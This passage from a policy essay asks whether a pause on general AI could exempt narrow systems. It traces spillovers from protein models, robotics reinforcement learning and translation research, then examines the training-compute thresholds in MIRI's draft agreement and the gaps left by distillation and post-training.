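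These models are hard to classify because they apply a general method to narrow data. A regulator who tested ESM-2 would call it narrow because it cannot write a sentence of English, but its training code differs little from a language model's. The largest protein models also use enough computing that a limit on training compute could affect them. A company that had to stop training language models could keep its engineers in practice on protein models, though so far techniques have mostly moved from language to proteins. ESM-2, for instance, encodes positions in a sequence with a method taken from language models.

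### What came back from protein research

Protein research seems to have contributed very little to general models. Some of their components resemble parts of AlphaFold, but the resemblance usually has an explanation other than borrowing.

Triangle attention has been used in both protein and language models. In *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021) built a language model that stores information about every pair of words and updates it through a third word. This suits chains of reasoning: if x is the mother of y, and y is the mother of z, then x is the grandmother of z. On one test of parsing unfamiliar questions, their model got 89.1% exactly right, against 59.4% for the best transformer they compared it with. The paper appeared about five months after AlphaFold 2's, but Bergen and colleagues probably developed the idea independently, since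 they credit logic programming, do not cite AlphaFold, and believed that their triangular updates were new.

The design also scales badly, which is reason enough for developers of general models not to use it. Bergen and colleagues could train it on inputs of up to about a hundred items. For a text of 100,000 tokens, ordinary attention compares 10¹⁰ pairs, while triangle attention would compare 10¹⁵ triples.

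A better case is the gate that AlphaFold 2 places on the output of its attention layers, which *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research* describes as a way to adjust the network's output to its input. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of such gates for Alibaba's Qwen models. The best was

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the output of attention, X is the layer's input, and W is the learned weights. The function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry, so a gate value near 0 blocks information that is useless at that point. AlphaFold 2 has essentially the same gate in the same place.

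The gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 in a model with 15 billion parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The gate also reduced the share of attention that went to the first token of a text, whatever that token was, from 46.7% to 4.8%. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has the gate in the quarter of its layers that use full attention.

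The gate in this leading general model may not have come from protein modelling, even though it looks as if it did. Qiu and colleagues trace gates back to the LSTM, a network design from 1997, and name a 2023 paper on compressing transformers as the closest earlier work. They don't cite AlphaFold. It may still have influenced them, but both teams could easily have taken the idea from the same older research.

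The case that general AI got recycling from protein modelling is weaker still. Some experimental language models pass a text through the same layers several times, much as AlphaFold 2 reuses its network. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) traces this line of work to the Universal Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, before AlphaFold 2 existed.

The clearest measured benefit to a general model came from protein data rather than from a protein model. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2026), Liu, Shi and colleagues turned 1,000 known protein structures into 12,000 questions with checkable answers, such as whether the 23rd and 147th amino acids in one touch. They used these questions and the structures' coordinates to post-train Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model. Its average score on ten tests of spatial, graph, scientific and general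 reasoning rose from 45.09% to 48.33%.

They also tested whether the model had merely practised answering questions. Training on answers from a random, made-up shape raised the average by only 0.92 points, and training on shuffled answers did not raise it, so the content of real structures seems to matter. However, Google's Gemma-4-12B gained only 0.07 points from the questions, and Qwen gained less when trained on 4,000 proteins instead of 2,000. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the model learned to reason better, made better use of existing abilities, or adapted to the answer format.

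If the effect holds up in larger models, a ban on protein modelling would still do little to prevent it. The structures come from a public archive that biologists have contributed to since the 1970s, and anyone can write a program that turns them into questions.

Researchers moved between protein modelling and general AI more freely than technical components did. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Oriol Vinyals, who worked on AlphaStar and Gemini, both co-authored the AlphaFold 2 paper. AlphaFold also brought prestige. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and it is probably the best-known evidence that AI can advance science. This may well have helped Google DeepMind attract money and staff for general models, though it is hard to say how much. If the only concern is whether AlphaFold's methods would transfer to general AI, a regulator who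 had permitted it as a narrow system would so far have been right.

### From simulated walking to ChatGPT

The case that robotics changed general AI is much stronger than the case for protein modelling. In the mid-2010s, reinforcement learning researchers often tested their algorithms on simulated robots with legs. A program called the policy chooses how to move the joints at each moment and gets a reward when the robot moves forward without falling.

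Policy-gradient methods train such a program by making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The measure of "better than expected" is the advantage, which *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) defines as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected total reward after the program takes action a in situation s, and V is the average total reward expected from that situation. A single update that is too large can ruin a walk that was nearly working. The robot then mostly gathers experience of falling over, which makes the walk hard to recover.

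John Schulman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed this in 2015 with trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The "trust region" is a limit on how far each update can change the policy's behaviour. TRPO worked well, but it was awkward to program because it required solving a constrained optimisation problem at each step.

In the same year they published generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which deals with a different difficulty. When a robot falls, the mistake may have happened many movements earlier. GAE uses a second network to estimate V and computes, at each time step t, how much better or worse things went than that network had predicted:

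δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then adds up these surprises, giving less weight to later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate uses rewards from later steps. At 0 the estimate relies heavily on the second network's predictions, which may be wrong, while at 1 it relies on the rewards received, which depend a lot on luck. Schulman and colleagues used GAE to teach simulated figures to run and to get up off the ground.

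Schulman then moved to OpenAI, where he and others developed a simpler replacement for TRPO. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested on simulated robots and Atari games, maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

over the actions that the program has recently taken. In this formula r is not a reward. It is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so it equals 1 if nothing has changed. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.

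Suppose ε is 0.2, the old policy chose a movement with a probability of 10%, and the movement worked out well, with an advantage of 1. Raising the probability to 12% increases the formula's value from 1 to 1.2. Raising it further, even to 20%, adds nothing, so one batch of experience provides no incentive to go past 12%. If the movement worked out badly, with an advantage of −1, lowering its probability below 8% doesn't increase the value any further.

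The "min" matters when an update has made a bad movement more likely. If the movement's probability has risen to 15%, the formula gives −1.5 rather than the clipped −1.2, so training still pushes the probability back down. Because clipping keeps changes small, developers can use each batch of experience for several updates instead of one.

Training a chat assistant raises the same problems. The situation is the user's request and the answer so far, each action is the next token, and the reward is a score from a reward model that has learned people's preferences. Developers use GAE to estimate which of several hundred tokens made an answer good. Clipping and a separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model both help prevent a large update from turning a fluent model into one that writes high-scoring nonsense. OpenAI used GAE alongside PPO to train InstructGPT.

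DeepSeek later trained R1 with GRPO, a variant of PPO that keeps the clipped ratio but drops GAE and the second network. GRPO computes each answer's advantage from how far its reward is above or below the average for all the answers sampled for the same question. Developers have published many other variants, which commonly use some form of clipping.

Robotics contributed little to PPO beyond test problems. Schulman and colleagues wanted general algorithms, and they used simulated robots because these cost little and posed difficult problems. No robot maker had to solve a practical problem first, and PPO contains no knowledge about legs or motors. Robotics benefited from PPO quickly. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, uses it to train a legged robot to skate.

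A rule that classified research by its task would have permitted the work on TRPO and GAE as simulated walking, and a compute limit would hardly have affected it. The formulas would have been a better guide, because they require only a program that assigns probabilities to actions and a numerical score for the results. Any regulator who read them could have seen that they would apply to much more than walking, though it would have been much harder in 2015 to foresee chat assistants.

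### Robots and cars that start from general models

Since about 2023 the main flow has reversed and now runs from general AI to narrow applications. For *RT-2* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind took two vision-language models, which accept images and text and produce text, and trained them further on recordings of robot movements. They wrote each movement as a short string of text tokens, so the models could output an arm motion the same way they output a sentence. They also kept some of the original web data in the training mix.

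The general model had learned from the web what many objects look like and what people call them. Robot recordings contain very little of this information. In tests with objects, backgrounds and rooms absent from the robot data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time. Google's previous model, RT-1, which had not started from a vision-language model, succeeded 32% of the time.

The researchers also tested how much the starting point mattered. A network with 5 billion parameters succeeded in 9% of trials when trained on robot data alone, and in 44% when it started from its general training. A version with 55 billion parameters reached 63%. The jump from 9% probably exaggerates the benefit, because a network that large needs far more robot data than anyone had. RT-1 did better than 9% with only 35 million parameters. For a team that would otherwise have used the best available alternative, the doubling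 from 32% to 62% is a fairer estimate of the benefit of starting from general training.

Google DeepMind similarly built Gemini Robotics (2025) on Gemini 2.0, its main general-purpose model at the time. The company reported that Gemini Robotics more than doubled the performance of other leading robot models on a test of generalization. Some of those models were also built on general models, so starting from one doesn't explain the whole gain.

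Developers of driving systems are also starting to use general models. In January 2026 Nvidia introduced Alpamayo 1, a driving model with about 10 billion parameters that explains its decisions in words. Nvidia built it on Cosmos-Reason, its vision-language model for reasoning about the physical world. It made the first version of Cosmos-Reason by post-training a general model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has used Gemini to help train a part of its system that interprets rare and complicated scenes. Waymo's cars had carried passengers without a safety driver for years before that, so a driving system can work without a general model, though perhaps less well in unusual situations.

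### What a freeze on general models would do to narrow products

A partial pause that spares robots and cars may therefore affect them anyway, depending on what it freezes. If companies may keep using existing general models, a robot maker that has a copy of the weights can carry on and can still improve its product with more robot data. A maker that rents access to a model is in a weaker position, because the model's owner may withdraw that access. If a regulator also restricted the use of existing general models, products built on them might have to leave the market.

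Even the mildest version would stop the improvements that robot makers now get from others' work. *RT-2* welcomes the prospect that robot learning would advance along with other fields, and the rise from 44% to 63% with a larger base model suggests how much this can help. It is uncertain how much robotics would lose in practice, because robot data are scarce and collecting more might help as much as a better base model.

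An exemption for robotics could remove this loss only by creating a loophole. If it covered the general model on which a robot's software is built, a company could train a better vision-language model and call it a robot component. If it excluded that model, it would protect only the last stage of training. The exception for self-driving cars in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the same problem, because a car's software may now include a model derived from a general one.

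Some valuable narrow systems don't have this dependence. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 from scratch on protein data, and SimpleFold builds on ESM-2, which is itself a protein model. The strongest medical example comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support.

In the final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported that radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interim results, on 80,033 women, had also favoured AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women with AI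 and 5.1 without, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The software in the trial was Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as based on a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition network in use decades before today's general models. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, the developers trained, validated and tested version 1.7.0 on more than a million mammograms.

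Transpara is therefore a specialised image classifier, and neither of these descriptions mentions an underlying language model or other general-purpose model. Hospitals could keep using it during a complete freeze on general models, and ScreenPoint could keep improving it with more mammograms. Convolutional networks came from general research on image recognition, so a freeze in the 1980s might have prevented Transpara, but a freeze today would deprive it only of methods that nobody has invented yet.

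## Whether spillovers can be predicted

Research on simulated walking and Atari games produced methods that developers of general AI still use, while Deep Blue and AlphaFold contributed almost nothing to general AI. But these projects are all famous, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary ones contribute. A regulator sorting next year's proposals would need to know what share of narrow projects go on to advance general AI, and how many of those a reviewer could recognise beforehand.

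### Where the parts of a general model came from

As far as developers disclose their designs, leading general models commonly use the following seven components:

| Component | What it does | First problem | Did its inventors expect wider use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (1991) | Sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network | Dividing up a learning task, with vowel recognition as the test | Yes, as a general learning method |
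| Adam (2014) | Decides how far to adjust each weight during training | Training any large model | Yes |
| Attention (2014) | Weighs parts of the input by relevance | Machine translation | They discussed only translation in their abstract |
| Residual connections (2015) | Add a layer's input back to its output | Training very deep image-recognition networks | Yes, including outside images |
| Layer normalisation (2016) | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range | Training recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step | Yes, for neural networks in general |
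| Transformer (2017) | Processes a whole sequence at once with attention | Machine translation | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Rewards answers that a computer can verify | No single first paper | It varied |

The Adam optimiser would have been easy to classify as general research, because Kingma and Ba (2014) presented it as a method for problems with a lot of data or many parameters and tied it to no particular application. Layer normalisation and mixture of experts were also presented as general methods, though their inventors tested them on particular tasks.

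Residual connections are a less obvious example. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used them to improve image recognition by making deep networks easier to train. Each block of layers learned a correction to its input instead of a whole new output. The resulting networks had up to 152 layers, eight times as many as a well-known earlier design, and won the main image-recognition competition of 2015. A reviewer who asked what difficulty the project removed, rather than what task it served, would have seen that developers of other neural networks had the same difficulty.

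Reinforcement learning on checkable answers grew out of several lines of work. Game programs had long learned from results that a computer could verify. In 2017, researchers at Salesforce used a similar reward to train a program to turn questions into database queries. They ran each query and rewarded the program if the query returned the right result. As with the poker research, a reviewer at the time would have had little reason to connect this narrow language task with general AI.

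### The transformer as a translation project

Attention was first developed to improve translation programs. In 2014 a typical neural translation program compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, however long the sentence was, and wrote the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, and let the program search the source sentence for the relevant parts each time it wrote a word. By 2017 other researchers had used forms of attention for reading comprehension and for summarising text.

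Nearly all of these programs still used recurrent networks, which have to finish with one word before they start on the next. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that form the rows of Q, K and V. Multiplying a word's query by every word's key gives a relevance score for each pair, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for each word is the weighted average of all the values.

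A recurrent layer processes a 50-word sentence in 50 sequential steps, while an attention layer processes all 50 words at once, which suits graphics processors. The larger of the two main models trained for three and a half days on eight such processors. It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier system, as measured by BLEU. BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. Training took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/43,000 of the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

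The design also relied on three other components from the table. The output of each part of a layer is

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

where x is the input and "Sublayer" is the attention step or a small ordinary network. Adding x back is a residual connection, and LayerNorm is layer normalisation. Adam trained the whole model. Residual connections had thus travelled from image recognition to translation in 18 months, and layer normalisation had arrived less than a year after its inventors published it.

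A careful reader of "Attention Is All You Need" could have told in June 2017 that it was more than translation research. Vaswani and colleagues described step-by-step processing as a constraint on language modelling too. They tested the transformer on parsing the grammatical structure of English sentences, where it matched or beat most specialised programs with little tuning, and they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. They did not write about a single model that could do many different tasks. The paper and code were also already public, so it was too late to stop anything. A good reviewer with only a proposal to read in 2016 might still have asked who else was struggling with slow recurrent networks.

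### The papers that led nowhere

The table lists only successful components and their origins. Two of the seven came from translation and one from image recognition, so work on particular applications clearly matters to general AI. But the table omits the papers on translation and image recognition that contributed nothing. Even if every component had come from narrow research, the chance that a given narrow project would produce one could still be tiny.

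Vaswani and colleagues reported results for a few of the missing cases. They compared the transformer with five other designs for translation, all published in 2016 or 2017. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which Noam Shazeer had also worked on. The other four used recurrent or convolutional networks, which developers of leading language models have mostly abandoned, although some have brought back newer kinds of recurrence. Two of the six approaches therefore became standard in general models, though all six projects would have looked much alike on an application form. The rate for translation research as a whole is surely far lower, since these six were among the best systems of their time.

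General methods often fail too. Researchers have published well over a hundred optimisers, but very few have been used to train a leading model. A rule against all new optimisers would have stopped Adam, along with a lot of work that made no difference.

Citations are a crude measure of influence, though they might help with the selection problem because databases also record the papers that nobody built on. "Attention Is All You Need", by Vaswani and colleagues, cites 40 works, three of them about image recognition. One supplied residual connections, another supplied a training technique called label smoothing, and the third served only as a comparison. A count of citations between subfields would give all three the same weight, and it would miss ideas that spread through staff, software or conversation.

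### Three attempts to trace inventions to their sources

Governments and scientists outside AI have tried to find out where useful inventions come from, usually to settle arguments about funding. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight to learn whether its research had been worthwhile. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They looked for knowledge that earlier weapons had not used, and traced each new idea from person to person back to its originator.

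*Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, lists 710 contributions, which the teams called events. The teams classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. In 98% of the science events, the researchers had been responding to a practical problem, so only one or two of the 710 events came from research done mainly to extend knowledge.

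More than 80% of the events found a use in more than one weapon system. The teams gave only a few examples of results that ended up far from their original purpose, such as a way of melting titanium and uranium that steelmakers adopted. Spillover between neighbouring projects was therefore normal, while distant spillover seems to have been rarer. Machine translation and chat assistants are probably neighbours in this sense, because they share data, hardware and mathematics. If so, these figures are a reason to doubt that narrow AI research will stay confined to its original application.

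Critics objected that the teams mostly looked back only about 20 years, which excluded the older science that later work depended on. The teams also counted every event equally, so the transistor counted the same as an improvement in welding. They had no control group and did not study failures. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged both gaps. It noted that failures are hard to define, citing the Navaho missile, which never entered service but was one of the richest sources of technology for other weapons. The tracing was fairly repeatable. When two teams separately studied the same torpedo, the team with the longer list found about 90% of the other's events.

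The National Science Foundation funds basic research, so it had good reason to dislike Hindsight's early results, and it commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traces the events that led to five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules. Some of these events date back to the 1850s. About 70% of all the events were "nonmission" research, done without regard to an application, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of ferrites, which early computers used for memory, goes back to work on crystal chemistry in 1895.

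TRACES also had weaknesses. Its sponsor had a stake in the result, and the team for each innovation classified events by its own judgement. The study stopped counting events when the innovation appeared, which left out much of the later engineering. It covered only five important innovations, all of which had succeeded.

In medicine, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known study of this kind in 1976. It covered the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine of the previous 30 years. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), they and their consultants examined about 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 of them essential. They reported that 41% of the articles essential to a later advance had no clinical aim when the work was done, and that 62% of the key articles came from basic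 research. Many people took the 62% figure as a reason to fund laboratory science, according to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003).

The 41% is the more relevant figure here because it covers work whose stated purpose would not have revealed its later use. Neither figure has held up well. Richard Smith called the study unscientific in 1987. In *From bedside to bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2010) tried to replicate it for newborn intensive care and concluded that the method, as published, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then applied a new method, based on publication databases, to five advances chosen by experts and found that only between 2% and 21% of the underlying research counted as basic. They warned against reading too much into this result as well, because their method had serious limits.

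The share of useful research that began without a practical aim ranges from almost none in Hindsight to about 70% in TRACES. Real differences between weapons and contraceptives may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from how far back the researchers looked and how they defined their categories. Reviewers who sorted AI projects by similar labels could expect similar disagreements. All of these studies began with successes, so they can't provide the base rate that a regulator needs.

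These studies are more useful for estimating how long spillovers take. Project Hindsight found that results from research on a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. Grant and colleagues found a lag of about 17 years. If AI moved at that pace, a spillover from permitted research would hardly matter during a five-year pause. But the transformer's components were developed and combined within three years, and chat assistants based on it reached the public about five years later.

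### What a reviewer could catch

Without a measured base rate, the best one can do is to work out what different rates would imply. Suppose that 2% of narrow projects feed general AI, and that a reviewer flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. For 1,000 projects, the result is:

| | Flagged | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds general AI | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Does not | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

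Only about 14% of the flagged projects are true cases, and a fifth of the true cases get through. More generally, if p is the base rate, s the share of true cases that the reviewer flags, and f the share of other projects flagged by mistake, then

share of flagged projects that are true cases = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

This share rises to 47% if the base rate is 10% instead of 2%, and falls to 4% if it is 0.5%. At a 2% base rate, the reviewer would have to wrongly flag only about 1.6% of the other projects, down from 10%, for half of the flagged projects to be true cases. That accuracy would be hard to achieve from proposals alone, before the research has been done.

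A regulator could reduce mistakes by sending the 114 flagged projects to a second reviewer and stopping only those flagged again. If that reviewer were equally accurate and made independent errors, the regulator would stop about 13 true cases and 10 other projects. But it would miss about seven of the 20 true cases, instead of four with a single reviewer. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a project that looks like ordinary translation research to one expert will probably look that way to another.

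The example also treats all true cases as equally important, but most contributions to general AI are small, and a few, like the transformer, change the whole field. If five projects of that importance came up during a pause and each had an 80% chance of being flagged, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The reviewer might be even less likely to flag the most original projects, since their uses are the hardest to imagine.

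### Whether leaks make sorting pointless

Almost any project has some chance of helping general AI, so any line between general research and narrow applications will let some spillovers through. How many get through depends on how unevenly that chance is spread across projects. Some opponents of a partial pause might conclude that no line is possible, but sorting projects is pointless only if all of them are about equally likely to help general AI.

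The evidence is against such an even spread. It was obvious that Adam was a general method and that Deep Blue's hand-written chess knowledge would be hard to use elsewhere. Even a mediocre reviewer can use differences like these. In the example above, stopping 114 projects at random would catch about two of the 20 that feed general AI, while the reviewer catches 16. About 0.45% of the projects the reviewer permits feed general AI, compared with 2% of all the projects.

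A better objection is that if everyone can copy a leaked method, stopping 16 useful projects may achieve little once the methods from the other four are public. How much those four matter depends partly on whether they can replace what was stopped. A second optimiser as good as Adam would add little, but an alternative to recurrence could make up for a great deal of missing work. It also depends on what developers are still allowed to do with a leaked method. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but turning it into a leading general model took far larger training runs, which a regulator can limit even after the method is public.

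## Limits on training compute

A limit on training compute forbids training a model with more than a set number of operations. A regulator can apply it without judging what a project is for. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. A developer can estimate the compute beforehand, and a numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a description. Scher and colleagues give the example of the 1974 treaty that capped US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

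### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula comes close:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

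The formula also works for some narrow models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a Californian research nonprofit, released with its partners in 2025, is a language model for genomes. It reads DNA one letter at a time and predicts the next letter. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, so

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about two thirds of the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek later turned into R1.

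It is easy to use the wrong parameter count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The smaller count gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about right, while the larger one gives 6 × 10²⁵.

Repeated data can instead make a compute estimate too low. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion parameters and trained on 771 billion unique tokens, which would take 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP if each token were used once. Its developers reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies that the model went through the data more than twice. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a company that counted each token once would appear to comply when it had exceeded the limit.

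The formula fails for AlphaFold 2 because the network applies the same parameters to every pair of amino acids. An inspector can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and the running time. The 128 processor cores that trained AlphaFold 2 could together do at most about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even at that speed, which no real run reaches, they would have done only 7.5 × 10²¹ operations in 11 days.

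### MIRI's thresholds

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has four rules for training runs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

"Existing" means created before the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those models, but they could stop large modifications.

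To get approval for a training run, the developer must give the coalition's technical body an estimate of the compute and access to all the training code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing before training starts. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

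To enforce these limits, governments would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared and monitored sites within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

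The size of the permitted cluster follows from how long it needs to reach each threshold. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format, and training might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen chips then manage

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

The chips reach 10²² operations in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and 50% utilization. Under those assumptions, the same chips reach 10²² in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so developers can't make a run look smaller by using 8-bit numbers.

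A laboratory with 16 unmonitored chips could cross the lower threshold unnoticed within weeks, but would need far longer to cross the upper one. A hundred such laboratories working together could cross the upper threshold in about a week, under the faster assumptions and with no losses from coordination. The draft therefore treats chips in different places as one cluster if a fast connection links them or if they share a job, and it restricts research on training across scattered machines.

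Finding small clusters would be the hardest part. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 chips is well below what anyone could reliably detect from outside, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, domestic police and informers.

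### Narrow and general models on one scale

Narrow models do not all use less compute than general ones. The figures below are estimates from the formula, except for AlphaFold 2 and ESM3:

| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Narrow | Below 10²² | Free |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | Narrow | 1.0 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 8.6 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
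| ESM3 | Narrow | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Narrow | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

Qwen3-4B, a small language model that Alibaba released in 2025, can write code, translate and answer questions on most subjects. No single limit on training compute can stop Qwen3-4B without also stopping ESM3, a narrow model of proteins.

The errors are not equally serious, though. Qwen3-4B is general but far weaker than today's leading models, and Scher and colleagues do not expect models of its size to be dangerous with current methods. Permitting it matters mainly because researchers can use runs of that size to test ideas for larger ones. Prohibiting Evo 2 would take a useful tool from biologists and barely delay general AI.

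That suggests a higher limit. Leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to David Sacks in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), or roughly 450 times the compute of the larger Evo 2. A limit of 10²⁵ would allow a genome model with four times Evo 2's compute and still stop every run near the frontier. But it would also allow new models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made a strong reasoning model. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so this limit would be close to the one in the 2023 open letter.

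MIRI's draft keeps the low limit but allows exemptions. The technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe, although the United States and China can each veto the decision. An exempt project could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and the body could approve smaller ones by default. Evo 2 would be a good candidate for an exemption. However, somebody would have to judge which large projects are truly narrow, and a compute limit was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

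### Distilled and post-trained models

Small general models have become much better, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B this way and said it could rival the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven months earlier. By the formula, Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about nine times as much as Qwen3-4B. The compute used to train the larger model in distillation does not count towards the small model's total, and developers could still distill from existing large models during a pause.

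Post-training can also add a lot of skill with very little compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an existing Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with worked answers. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, against 9.3% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. If we generously assume that each example was 10,000 tokens long and that the model went through them three times, the formula gives 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is a twentieth of MIRI's cap on post-training and less than half of the amount above which a run needs approval.

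R1 itself is a closer case. DeepSeek later reported that its training took about 147,000 chip-hours on top of the 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3. If the chips were equally efficient in both, the post-training of R1 took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the cap. But in reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating answers and usually work less efficiently, so the true figure may be below 10²³. The cap might therefore not have stopped one of the best-known reasoning models of 2025, so it is not a very firm barrier.

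The cap also applies to each run separately, so a developer could train a model over several runs, each slightly below the cap. Adding up all the compute used to train a model would prevent this. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, counts compute this way.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model would have fallen far below this threshold, since its distillation cost about $6,400 on the generous assumptions above and at $2 per chip-hour.

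These leaks are limited because the student and the post-trained model both get most of their ability from an earlier large training run, and a pause would stop new runs of that size. Developers could keep getting more out of the models that existed when the pause began, but they would have no stronger teacher model unless somebody found a way to build one with less compute.

### How the limit ages

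Researchers keep finding such ways. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If the yearly gain is g, a small run catches up with one that is 100 times larger after

years = log 100 / log g

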